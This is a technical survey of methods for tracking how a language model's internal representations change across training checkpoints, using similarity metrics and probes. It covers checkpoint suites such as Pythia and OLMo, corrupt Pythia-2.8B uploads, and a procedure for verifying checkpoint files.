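# Tracking how a language model's representations change during training, with similarity metrics and probes

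## What is measured when checkpoints are compared

A language model starts as a neural network with random weights, and training changes those weights over hundreds of thousands of small updates until the network predicts text well. Most researchers who study the inside of such models look at the finished network, but some study how it developed. They save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, run the same text through each one and compare the internal vectors it produces. They use similarity metrics, which express in one number how alike two sets of vectors are, and linear probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of the text from the vectors alone. They hope to learn when a model comes to encode, say, the grammatical number of a noun, and whether this happens gradually or in a short stretch of training.

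### From text to an activation matrix

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns from a large body of unlabelled text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-type models predict each token from the tokens before it. BERT-type models predict some tokens that are hidden from them, using the tokens on both sides. The loss measures the prediction error as the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, and perfect prediction would give a loss of zero.

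A step is one update of the weights. The training program computes how the loss on a batch of text changes with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, one step consumes 2,097,152 tokens. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. A seed is the random number that fixes a run's initial weights, its data order, or both. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights but usually reach nearly the same loss.

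Most current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a vector for each token (768 numbers in GPT-2 Small) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a token's vector *h* becomes *h* + *f*(*h*, the vectors of other tokens). This running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, so that the vector at a verb can include information about its subject, and a feed-forward part, which treats every position separately. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) write the feed-forward output for an input x as W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out, where σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each number separately. Each entry of σ(W_in x + b_in) is the activation of one neuron. After the last layer, the model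 converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

To compare two checkpoints, a researcher runs the same texts through both and records one layer's vectors from each in an activation matrix, with one row per input token and one column per dimension. The rows of the two matrices must refer to the same tokens in the same order, but the columns need not correspond or even be equal in number. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) represents a neuron by its column, which lists its outputs over the chosen inputs, and a layer by the space its columns span. Two neurons are then alike if they respond alike to the same inputs, regardless of their positions in the networks. Every comparison therefore depends on the chosen inputs.

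### Geometry, decodability and behaviour

Between an early checkpoint and a late one, a model can change in geometry (how its vectors are arranged), decodability (what information a classifier can extract from them) and behaviour (what it outputs). Each kind of change needs its own method of measurement, and subject-verb agreement in English is a convenient example for showing why.

Checkpoints can be compared by their behaviour, for example on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in a word or two, with one sentence grammatical and the other not. *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the pair "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score. For a GPT-type model, the score is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues used RoBERTa, a BERT-type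 model, and hid one word at a time and averaged the results. A checkpoint with random weights should pass about half the pairs, while a late checkpoint passes most of them. A checkpoint that has learned word frequencies but no grammar should also pass about half if the set balances singular and plural subjects, because it favours the more common verb form whatever the subject.

A linear probe for the same property learns to predict whether the subject is singular or plural from the residual-stream vector at a chosen position, while the model's weights stay frozen. Its accuracy can be high even at an early checkpoint, because the vector at "casseroles" identifies the word even in an untrained model, and a probe with enough examples can learn which words are plural. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found something similar in a small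 image classifier, where the untrained, randomly weighted layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. The task is harder when the probe is placed at "window" in "the casseroles near the window", because the subject's number has to come from another position, so one would expect a wider gap between early and late checkpoints.

A similarity metric uses no labels. Comparing an early checkpoint with the final one on a thousand agreement sentences gives a single score that reflects everything that distinguishes the sentences, including topic, position, word frequency and grammatical number. Plotting this score for each training checkpoint against the final one gives a convergence curve, which can rise steeply whether the model is learning agreement or something else.

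Similarity metrics and probes can give very different results for the same two checkpoints. In a constructed example, two of four sentences have singular subjects and two have plural ones, and each pair has one sentence about food and one about law. Suppose that the vectors at the early checkpoint encode only number, in a single column with the values 1, 1, −1, −1. The late checkpoint keeps that column and adds a second one that encodes topic, with the values 3, −3, 3, −3. A probe for number scores perfectly at both checkpoints. CKA, a metric that compares the pairwise similarities among inputs and runs from 0 to 1, gives 0.11, because topic now dominates the distances between sentences. SVCCA, which averages the correlations between best-matched directions regardless of their size, gives 1. Suppose instead that both checkpoints have the topic column and the later one adds a number column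 with values of only 0.3 and −0.3. CKA stays above 0.999, while the probe goes from chance to a perfect score. The vectors alone don't determine the model's output in either case, because it depends on whether the weights in later layers use the number column to compute the probability of the verb.

In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) followed image classifiers and two recurrent language models (an older design that reads text one word at a time) through training. Many directions in the activations kept changing well after performance had reached its final level, while those that settled early stayed settled. The researchers therefore regarded the continued change as noise that the task did not require. If they are right, a convergence curve that is still climbing late in training need not mean that the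 model is still learning anything useful.

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, trained classifiers to predict parts of speech, semantic tags and topic from a two-layer recurrent model's representations at each of its 50 epochs, or passes through the data. The classifier scores stayed roughly flat while the representations and the model's accuracy changed considerably, and they concluded that such classifiers are ineffective for studying learning dynamics. This conclusion looks too strong. They suspected that a classifier can learn each word's most common tag from any vector that identifies the word, which is plausible for the current word's tag but less so for the next word's, which they also tested. The timing of the measurements may also have contributed to the flat scores. With 227 million training tokens and 1,400 tokens per batch,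 the first epoch already contained about 160,000 updates, so an early rise in the scores would have been over before the first measurement.

Later studies that sampled earlier checkpoints did find such a rise. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, probed ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, over a million training steps. Scores for parts of speech rose quickly in the first 100,000 steps and then levelled off. Scores for semantic roles (who did what to whom) peaked near step 150,000 and then fell slightly. Decodability can therefore fall while the model is still getting better at its training task, at least in the layer they examined.

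Liu and colleagues compared about 62 checkpoints of RoBERTa. Their linguistic probes made 97% of their total improvement within the first 20% of training, and the model's performance on subject-verb agreement reached the same mark at least as fast. These results don't show whether a given property became decodable before or after it affected the model's behaviour, because the probes and the agreement test covered different properties. The probes predicted parts of speech, phrase boundaries, names and syntactic links, but not the number of the subject, which determines agreement.

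### Why neurons do not line up

Comparing neuron 17 of one checkpoint with neuron 17 of another is meaningless when the checkpoints come from separately trained models, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. Let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons of a feed-forward layer. Then W_out Pᵀ σ(P W_in x + P b_in) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in), since the activation function σ acts on each entry separately and Pᵀ undoes P. The reordered layer has different weights but computes the same function. One feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons and therefore 4,096 factorial equivalent orderings, and the random seed determines which one a training run produces.

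Putting the neurons in the right order would not be enough to match models trained from different seeds. Gurnee and colleagues compared models trained from five seeds. For every neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others, over 100 million tokens. They counted a neuron as universal if its best correlations were, on average, more than 0.5 higher than those the same search found after the neurons were randomly mixed. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (1.3%) qualified, and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. They concede that the threshold is arbitrary, and the count is sensitive to it. Nandan, Chou and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Small in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) and got 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6. At all of these thresholds, the great majority of neurons have no close counterpart.

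Models can learn the same things even when their individual neurons don't match. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on the same toy problem and found that their most active neurons looked unrelated, while the best-matched combinations of neurons were almost identical apart from sign. The networks had spread the same content differently over their neurons. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) therefore require a similarity metric to ignore both reorderings and rotations of the columns. The usual random starting weights favour no direction over another, so there is no reason to expect two runs to settle on the same axes.

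Checkpoints of one run share their initial weights, and each step changes the weights only slightly, so neuron 17 at step 20,000 is an altered version of neuron 17 at step 10,000. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence from image classifiers. A single reordering of neurons that aligns two trained networks also aligns their partly trained versions at each matching point in training, which would be surprising if neurons regularly swapped roles.

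For language models the evidence is more direct but more mixed. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied models in which only some subnetworks process each token. They ranked neurons by the size of their contribution and compared each neuron's rank between adjacent checkpoints. The median correlations were 0.842 to 0.939 during pretraining and 0.997 to 0.998 during the stages of training after it. Neurons therefore mostly kept their rank between pretraining checkpoints, but with appreciable reshuffling. A stable rank does not establish that a neuron's role is stable, because the neuron can contribute as much as before while responding to different inputs. Nandan and colleagues found that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, with more persisting in the last layers and fewer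 in the middle ones. Their checkpoints were at 25%, 50% and 75% of training, so the figure does not cover the early period, when the weights change most.

Individual dimensions are therefore comparable between nearby checkpoints in a run, but less so between distant ones. The same limit applies to a frozen probe, which is trained at one checkpoint and applied unchanged to the others. It fails if the information has moved to another direction, even if all of it is still there. A refit probe, which the researcher trains anew at every checkpoint, does not depend on the information staying in the same direction.

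### Transitions and reorganizations

Studies of training often describe phases, jumps and phase transitions without defining them. For comparing measurements, it is useful to define a transition as a change concentrated in a short part of training. Any curve can have one, whether it plots loss, probe accuracy or similarity. How abrupt a change looks depends on the horizontal axis, because a rise that fills a third of a plot with a logarithmic axis may take up only the first hundredth of one with a linear axis. The onset of a change is the first checkpoint at which a measurement passes a stated threshold and stays above it, and a change can have an onset whether or not it is abrupt.

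A reorganization is a change in the geometry of activations that is larger than noise, drift and changes of scale would produce. Noise comes from using a limited sample of tokens. Drift is the steady change between any two checkpoints a given distance apart in training. Scale changes when all vectors grow longer but keep the same arrangement. A reorganization may happen slowly, and the loss may drop sharply without one.

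*Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) illustrates the pattern that people look for, which is high similarity between checkpoints within a phase and low similarity between phases. It found this pattern in the activations of the open model OLMo-2. The activations differed considerably between the second and third phases, yet predicted recorded human brain activity about equally well in both. The pattern is good evidence of a transition in geometry. Before calling it a reorganization, one would also want to know how far apart in training the checkpoints on either side of the transition are, because widely spaced checkpoints differ through drift alone.

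### A short history

Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA in 2017, mostly for image classifiers, and used it to show that layers near the input reach their final state first. An appendix repeats the analysis for a recurrent language model, but Saphra and Lopez published the first full study of a language model in 2018. Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA in 2019, partly because metrics of the SVCCA family can't measure similarity meaningfully when a layer has more dimensions than there are inputs. In 2016, Alain and Bengio had already compared probes at the start and end of training, and Saphra and Lopez later trained classifiers at every epoch. From 2020, Chiang and colleagues, and then Liu and colleagues, probed pretrained transformers at many checkpoints. Each group had to train its own model, which for ALBERT took eight days on one specialized processor and cost about 700 dollars.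 Public checkpoints began to make this unnecessary in 2021, when Liu and colleagues released theirs and the MultiBERTs project published BERT models trained from many seeds. In 2023, *Pythia* provided 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on public data in the same order.

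## Choosing a training suite and verifying its checkpoints

When a measurement differs between two neighbouring checkpoints, the change happened somewhere between them, and it is impossible to tell more precisely when from the published weights. The spacing of a suite's checkpoints therefore limits what a study can find, as do the model sizes, seeds and training stages the suite includes. The checkpoint files also need checking before use, since several of those published for one Pythia model do not contain the weights from the training step on their label.

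### What the suites contain

EleutherAI trained the eight original Pythia sizes twice, once on the Pile, a collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens. *Pythia* puts the full Pile at 334 billion tokens and the deduplicated copy at 207 billion, so the standard models, trained on the full Pile, never finish a first pass, while the deduplicated models start a second pass near step 98,700. A change in a deduplicated model at that point may come from repeated data, and the standard model of the same size can serve as a control. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* adds nine more seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and a few 160M runs in which only the data order or only the initial weights differ.

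*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released BERT models from 25 seeds, but intermediate checkpoints for only five of them. Researchers at Stanford trained five GPT-2 Small models from different seeds. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses these alongside Pythia and OLMo, and lists the steps loaded for each model.

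The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released three generations of OLMo models. Recent checkpoint studies mostly use the second and third, which were trained in several stages and on far more text than Pythia. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (Ashoff and Rodu, 2026) describes the stages for the smallest OLMo 2 model. After the long first stage, Ai2 ran a shorter second stage three times, each time lowering the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) to zero. It then averaged the weights of the three resulting models, which it calls ingredients.

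| Suite | Sizes and seeds | Data and stages | Tokens per step | Checkpoints | First after step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8 sizes, 70M to 12B, in two data versions; 9 more seeds at five small sizes | The Pile, 300 billion tokens, one stage | 2.1 million | 154 per original model: steps 0, 1, 2, 4 … 512, then every 1,000 to 143,000 | 2.1 million tokens |
| GPT-2 Small (Stanford) | 124M, 5 seeds | OpenWebText, 209 billion tokens, one stage | about 0.5 million | From step 0 to 400,000, including steps 10, 50, 100, 150 and 200 | 5 million tokens or fewer |
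| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base, 25 seeds, 5 of them with intermediate checkpoints | Books and Wikipedia, one stage | 0.13 million | 28 per run: every 20,000 steps to 200,000, then every 100,000 to 2 million | 2.6 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B | About 4 trillion tokens for the 1B model, two stages, then averaging | about 2.1 million (1B), about 4 million (7B) | 267 for the 1B model | 0.6 billion tokens (1B) |
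| OLMo 3 | 7B and 32B | 5.9 trillion tokens for the 7B model, three stages | about 4.2 million (7B) | Stage 1 of the 7B model runs to step 1,413,814 | about 4 billion tokens (7B) |

The figures for GPT-2 and the 7B OLMo models are approximate because they come from dividing the total number of tokens by the number of steps. The GPT-2 total includes repeated text. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues give the GPT-2 dataset as 9 billion tokens, so each model was trained on the same text about 23 times.

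OLMo's extra training stages make it the natural choice for studying what happens after ordinary pretraining, but they also make checkpoints harder to place on a single time axis. OLMo 3 restarts its step count at each stage, so three different checkpoints are labeled "step 2,000". A new stage can also change the data and the learning rate together, so a jump in a similarity curve at the boundary does not show which change caused it. The final OLMo 2 1B model is an average of three models and does not lie on any training path, so it is a poor reference for convergence curves. The last checkpoint of the first stage, or of one of the three averaged models, is a better one.

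For events in the first billion tokens, Pythia is usually the best choice, and the GPT-2 models are a good second suite because they add random seeds. The MultiBERTs are mainly useful for checking whether a late change in a BERT-type model recurs across seeds. Storage also matters, since at two bytes per weight, all 154 checkpoints take up about 50 gigabytes for Pythia-160M and about 3.6 terabytes for Pythia-12B.

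### From steps to tokens

The number of tokens a checkpoint has trained on is its step number times the tokens per step. Pythia's step 1,000 comes after 1,000 × 2,097,152 tokens, or about 2.1 billion. The same step comes after about 4 billion tokens in the 7B OLMo models and 131 million in a MultiBERT. Curves from different suites therefore need to be plotted against tokens rather than steps. Even then, GPT-type and BERT-type models don't learn equally from each token. A Pythia model predicts practically every token in its training text, whereas a MultiBERT predicts at most 80 in each sequence of 512. The first trained MultiBERT checkpoint, at 2.6 billion tokens, has therefore learned from at most 410 million predictions.

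Up to step 2,000, each Pythia checkpoint after step 1 was trained on about twice as many tokens as the one before it. This spacing suits the study of changes that take at least a doubling of the training text. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, measured how much of the variation in Pythia's activations lies between broad categories of tokens, and found a sudden rise between steps 32 and 64, or 67 and 134 million tokens. The same rise would be impossible to date in OLMo 2 1B, which has no public checkpoint between steps 0 and 300. (Abrahao places the step-300 checkpoint at roughly 1 billion tokens, although 300 steps of 2.1 million tokens make 0.63 billion.) Shirin Abkenar and colleagues had the same problem with OLMo 3. In Pythia, the probabilities of correct word forms had begun to rise by about 100 million tokens. OLMo 3 would pass that point near step 24, but the first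 trained checkpoint they list is step 1,000.

Pythia's checkpoints are also sparse just after step 1,000, where their spacing stops doubling and becomes a fixed 1,000 steps. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the model trains on as much text as in all the steps before, whereas by step 100,000 a gap of that size is only 1% of the training so far. If a dip in a metric begins and ends within one of these early gaps, the published checkpoints won't show it.

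Even when a model has many published checkpoints, they can be far apart. OLMo 2 1B takes about 1.9 million steps to train on 4 trillion tokens, so its 267 published checkpoints must be more than 7,000 steps apart on average, although Ashoff and Rodu report that Ai2 saves a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps.

### The Pythia-2.8B files

Most open models are hosted in repositories on Hugging Face. In Pythia's repositories, each checkpoint has its own branch, named after its training step, such as "step1000". If the branch a user requests contains the wrong weight files, the loading program still loads them without an error, because they contain a valid model.

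*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (Li, 2026) traces five generations of uploads for the 2.8B model, some in the format of EleutherAI's training software. The standard version is corrupt in the three most recent generations.

| Upload | Repositories | Standard version | Deduplicated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pythia-2.7b and pythia-2.7b-deduped (older names) | No noticeable fault | No noticeable fault |
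| 2 | pythia-2.8b-v0 and pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0 | Identical to upload 1 | Identical to upload 1 |
| 3 | neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b and neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-deduped | Every checkpoint is a copy of the final one from uploads 1 and 2 | Same fault |
| 4 | neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1 and neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-deduped-v1 | Every checkpoint is the same and almost equals the final deduplicated model | Sound |
| 5 | pythia-2.8b and pythia-2.8b-deduped | In the single-file formats, same fault as upload 4; in the format split over several files, each checkpoint is a copy of the deduplicated one at the same step | Sound |

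Li compares two models by joining all the weights of each into one long vector and taking the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. The repeated checkpoint in upload 4 has a cosine above 0.99 with the final deduplicated model. The standard and deduplicated models of upload 2, which were trained separately, have a cosine of only about 0.45, so the value above 0.99 cannot be a coincidence.

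Upload 5 has the plain names that most users would load, and one of its two faults is much harder to notice than the other. With the single-file formats, every checkpoint gives the same result, so a plot over training is a flat line. With the split format, the plot looks normal because the weights come from successive steps of a real training run, but it is the wrong run. A researcher who used these split files to compare the standard and deduplicated models would find them identical throughout training, and might conclude that deduplication has no effect.

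Li mainly asked whether even the sound deduplicated 2.8B model had been trained on the right data. Other researchers had noticed signs that it might not have been. Li trained the published step 0 weights on the standard Pile and on the deduplicated Pile, then checked which result was closer to the published checkpoints. The standard Pile came closer in every setting in which Li tried both. In the closest reproduction, the straight-line distance between the weight vectors was 2.36 with the standard Pile and 2.63 with the deduplicated one. As a control, Li ran the same test on the deduplicated 70M model, whose data nobody had questioned. There the deduplicated Pile came closer, with a distance of 113.3 against 121.7 at step 1,000. The 2.8B model also resembled the older standard model more than the older deduplicated one at all four steps compared, though Li calls this signal extremely noisy.

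Li considers the evidence "convincing but not conclusive", which seems right. The differences are small, and the repeated 2.8B runs are not independent tests, since they all start from the same weights and compare the same two datasets. But the control gave the opposite result, which rules out the simplest alternative, that the standard Pile always comes closer with this method. If Li is right, the retrained Pythia suite has no 2.8B model trained on deduplicated text, and comparisons between the two data versions should leave this size out. The split files in the standard repository would then happen to hold a model trained on the data that their name implies.

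Three studies from 2026 encountered the faulty files. Abrahao noticed that the curve for Pythia-2.8B was flat and found that all eight checkpoints were the final model. Abrahao attributed this to how the software loaded branches, but given Li's audit, the files themselves are a more likely cause. The study omits the model from its training curves but keeps the final checkpoint in its comparison of finished models. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, dropped Pythia-2.8B because of duplicate weights, and for the other sizes they report how many checkpoints with distinct weights they used. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, caught the problem before collecting any data by requiring the weights of every checkpoint in a run to have a different hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and practically any change to the data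 changes it. Xun then switched to a version that passed the test but does not name it, so readers can't tell whether the 2.8B results come from the older training run or the newer one.

Li adds in a postscript that EleutherAI was fixing the corrupt files. Xun dates Li's post to 25 February 2026 and cites a user's 6 March report to EleutherAI that early 2.8B checkpoints were identical. These dates don't show whether or when EleutherAI finished the repair. A repair also wouldn't fix faulty copies that people had already downloaded. For the standard 2.8B model, the v0 repository is the safest of the five uploads, but it lacks the dense early checkpoints.

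### Other traps in Pythia

EleutherAI trained the Pythia suite twice. According to the *Pythia-6.9B* model card, it did so to remove some discrepancies in the training settings, and benchmark performance did not differ between the two versions. The older models are still available with "v0" in their names, but some of their step labels are misleading. According to a v0 card, some of these models used batches of 4 million tokens and ran for 71,500 steps instead of 143,000. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, an unsigned set of notes on the suite, identifies them as the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models. EleutherAI doubled their step labels to match the other sizes, so "step1000" is update 500. This doesn't affect plots against tokens, but plots against updates are off by a factor of two for these three sizes.

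In the retrained suite, the 6.9B and 12B models were randomly initialized in a different way from the smaller models, because their configuration files lacked one of the initialization settings. This doesn't affect comparisons between checkpoints of the same model. But if the two largest models behave differently from the smaller ones early in training, the cause could be initialization as well as size. The learning rate also varies with size, from 0.001 for the 70M model to 0.00012 for the 12B model, so the same number of steps may not change the weights by the same amount.

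Until late February 2026, the repositories for the two smallest models, 14M and 31M, mistakenly held models trained on the deduplicated Pile. The additional seeds at these sizes used the standard Pile, so older comparisons between the original seed and the others mix a difference in seed with a difference in data.

The "main" branch, which loads by default, is not a safe substitute for the last checkpoint either, although it is described in the model card as corresponding exactly to step 143,000. According to the unsigned notes, the deduplicated 70M model's weight files on the main and step-143,000 branches match in one format but not in another. A later conversion could explain the mismatch even if the weights are identical, but only comparing the weights themselves would confirm that.

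### A procedure for checking checkpoints

Most of these faults are cheap to detect before extracting any activations.

1. Look up the commit identifier behind each branch name and load the checkpoint by that identifier. The owner of a repository can point a branch at new files at any time, whereas a commit identifier always refers to the same ones. Record the file format as well, since upload 5 of Pythia-2.8B has different faults in different formats.
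2. Download each checkpoint into its own directory, as Abrahao did for OLMo 2, so that the program cannot silently reuse a file from another step.
3. Load the weights and hash them in a fixed order. Hugging Face lists a hash for each large weight file, as on EleutherAI's page for a 2.8B upload, which allows a first check without downloading anything. But the same weights saved in two formats have different file hashes, so the final check has to use the loaded numbers.
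4. Require all hashes within a run to differ. Then compare them with the hashes of related runs at the same steps, such as the deduplicated version or another seed. Xun's rule covers only the first comparison, and the split files of Pythia-2.8B would pass it.
5. Plot the distance between each checkpoint's weights and those of the final checkpoint. It should be large at step 0 and reach zero only at the end. Calculate the same distance to the final checkpoint of related runs, because a near-copy, like the one in upload 4, has a new hash but almost no distance from the original.
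6. Measure the loss on a fixed text at several checkpoints. If the loss at step 0 is far below 10.8, the value for even guessing among 50,000 tokens, the file holds a trained model.

None of these checks can detect that a model learned from the wrong data. Li had to retrain the model to test that, which is impractical for most studies at 2.8 billion parameters. Confirming an important finding on a second model size or suite is easier.

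### Retraining with denser checkpoints

If an event falls between two published checkpoints, a researcher can retrain the model and save it more often. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) did this in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* to study a test in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The model does worse than chance for a while early in training, and the published checkpoints were too far apart to show the course of this dip. The new run has a checkpoint every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to step 3,000 and every 200 up to step 10,000. In this run, the model did worst at step 2,850.

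The retrained model is a new run with its own seed, so its low point may not fall at exactly the same step as the original's. Dahiya and Blondin compared the two models' loss on held-out text. The losses differed by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 onwards, but by 0.287 at step 1,000. The two models therefore agree well around the low point but much less closely at the start of the period that the dense checkpoints cover. Dating the beginning of the dip to within 50 steps in the retrained model would be weak evidence of when it began in the original.

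Another option is to resume the original run from a published checkpoint and save checkpoints more often. In Li's control experiment, the 70M model started from the published initial weights and trained on the deduplicated Pile, but its cosine similarity with the published checkpoints still fell from 0.9999 at step 128 to 0.93 at step 1,000. Small rounding differences between computers can grow with every update, and Li could not reproduce the original hardware setup. Resuming later in training also requires the optimizer's state, the running record of past gradients used to compute the next update. EleutherAI has published many of these files, but according to the unsigned notes, exact continuation from them is unproven. Anyone who fills a gap this way should train on to the next published checkpoint and measure how much the resumed run differs from it.

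## Extracting activations and choosing which checkpoints to compare

A similarity score between two checkpoints depends on which texts they process, which tokens and layers the researcher records, and how far apart the checkpoints are in training. Any of these choices can change the shape of a plot of similarity over training. A steady rise in similarity to the final checkpoint is weak evidence of convergence, because a random walk produces the same pattern.

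### Inputs and tokens

*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) used the same input for all checkpoints: the last batch of Pythia's training data, which holds 1,024 sequences of about 2,000 tokens. This batch matches the training text well, but the deduplicated models reached it on their second pass through the data, so late checkpoints had already trained on the same documents and early ones had not. Some of the measured change could therefore be memorization. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026), a study of networks that learn a series of tasks, avoids this problem by using a fixed set of held-out samples.

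A broad sample of text shows overall change, while a narrow one shows change in how the model represents particular material. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied subject-verb agreement with 3,577 sentence beginnings from BLiMP that stop just before the verb. Similarity scores can differ between input sets. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 image models on 23 datasets and found that the similarity of moderately similar pairs varied most across datasets. A convergence curve may stay in that range for much of training, so it is worth computing the curve on two kinds of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) did this for Pythia, using programming problems and web text.

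Recording the vector at every token shows how the model represents individual words, but common words then fill many of the rows in the activation matrix. Recording only the last token gives one row per text, and in a GPT-type model the last token is the only position whose vector can include information from the whole text. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) records the last token of each prompt just before the output layer, where the vector directly determines the next prediction.

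Averaging over a sentence in a GPT-type model mixes vectors computed from different amounts of context. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave a language model 1,024 image captions and measured how well its vectors matched those of an image model. Averaging over the prompt did no better than using the best single tokens near its end. They also found that averaging can raise the measured alignment between unrelated representations, so a curve based on averages needs a control with mismatched texts.

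For linear CKA, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that 10,000 diverse images were enough to estimate the similarity of two models on a very large image collection. That number does not carry over directly to tokens, because 10,000 tokens from ten documents are far less diverse than 10,000 images. A sample with a few tokens from each of several thousand documents is closer to the images in diversity. At two bytes per number, the activations for 10,000 tokens take up about 51 megabytes per layer and checkpoint in Pythia-2.8B, or about 250 gigabytes for all 32 layers and 154 checkpoints.

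### Activation site and layers

The residual stream shows what information is available to later layers, but it is less suitable for seeing what a single layer does. Suppose the stream entering a layer has a squared length of 9, and the layer adds a vector orthogonal to it with a squared length of 1. If the incoming stream is the same at a later checkpoint, but the layer adds a vector of the same length that is orthogonal to both the stream and the old addition, the cosine between the old and new additions is 0, while the cosine between the old and new output streams is still 0.9.

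Diehl Martinez and colleagues therefore recorded only what each attention and feed-forward part adds to the residual stream. This shows when a layer's contribution changes, although the cause may lie in earlier layers, whose output that layer receives.

Studies that record a single layer choose it for different reasons. Bayazit and colleagues used the middle layer (8 of 16 in Pythia-1B, 12 of 24 in the multilingual model BLOOM-1B) because earlier work had found more abstract linguistic information there. That work had tied the first and last layers more closely to reading the input and predicting the output. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) used the last layer after checking that its measures went through the same three phases in other layers.

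That check is necessary because layers do not always change together. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, found that the layers of an image transformer changed in step, while those of an older type of image network did not. Recording a single layer also won't reveal whether early layers settle before late ones. If storage is limited, recording every fourth layer is better than recording only one.

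### Three ways to pair checkpoints

| Layout | Question it answers | Scores for 154 checkpoints | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each checkpoint against the final one | How close is the representation to its final state? | 153 | Whether two early checkpoints resemble each other |
| Each checkpoint against the one before | When does the representation change most? | 153 | Whether small changes add up or cancel out |
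| Every checkpoint against every other | Which stretches of training have similar representations, and does the model return to an earlier one? | 11,781 | Little, but it costs the most |

Two early checkpoints can both have a similarity of 0.4 to the final one whether they are nearly identical or nearly unrelated to each other, and a convergence curve looks the same in both cases. Scores between neighbouring checkpoints can miss gradual change. If a vector turns by 0.9 degrees from each checkpoint to the next, the cosine similarity between neighbours is always 0.9999, but after 100 such turns in the same direction the vector is at right angles to where it started.

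The full matrix contains the other two layouts. Sharon and Dar computed it for each layer with CKA, using a dense selection of epochs from 4,000 epochs of training. Each row shows how similar one epoch is to all the others, so the row for epoch 0 compares the untrained network with the rest of training. Phases appear as square blocks of high values along the diagonal, and a sharp edge between two blocks marks a rapid change in the representations.

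Bayazit and colleagues also computed a full matrix, but they used the average cosine between a sentence's vectors at two checkpoints. Unlike CKA, this measure is sensitive to rotation, so it can be low for distant checkpoints even if the relations between sentences haven't changed.

A map that compares the layers within one checkpoint cannot replace any of these. In the image classifiers studied in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), such maps already showed a clear block pattern at checkpoints whose similarity to the final one was still low.

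### A convergence curve rises without convergence

Suppose that a vector with many coordinates starts at zero and follows a random walk that is not directed toward any endpoint. At each step, every coordinate moves by an independent random amount of the same typical size. Let x_t be the vector's position after *t* steps and x_T its position at the end. In high dimensions, the steps after *t* are nearly perpendicular to x_t, so the inner product of x_t and x_T is close to the squared length of x_t, which grows in proportion to *t*. The lengths of x_t and x_T grow as √t and √T, so the cosine between them is about t / (√t √T) = √(t/T).

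The cosine to the end point is thus 0.10 at 1% of the walk, 0.32 at 10%, 0.45 at 20% and 0.71 at 50%. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, which could easily be mistaken for rapid early learning followed by refinement. Singh, He and colleagues (2024), in *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, derived a general form of this result to compare with the weights of real networks, and a simulation with 10,000 parameters matched it.

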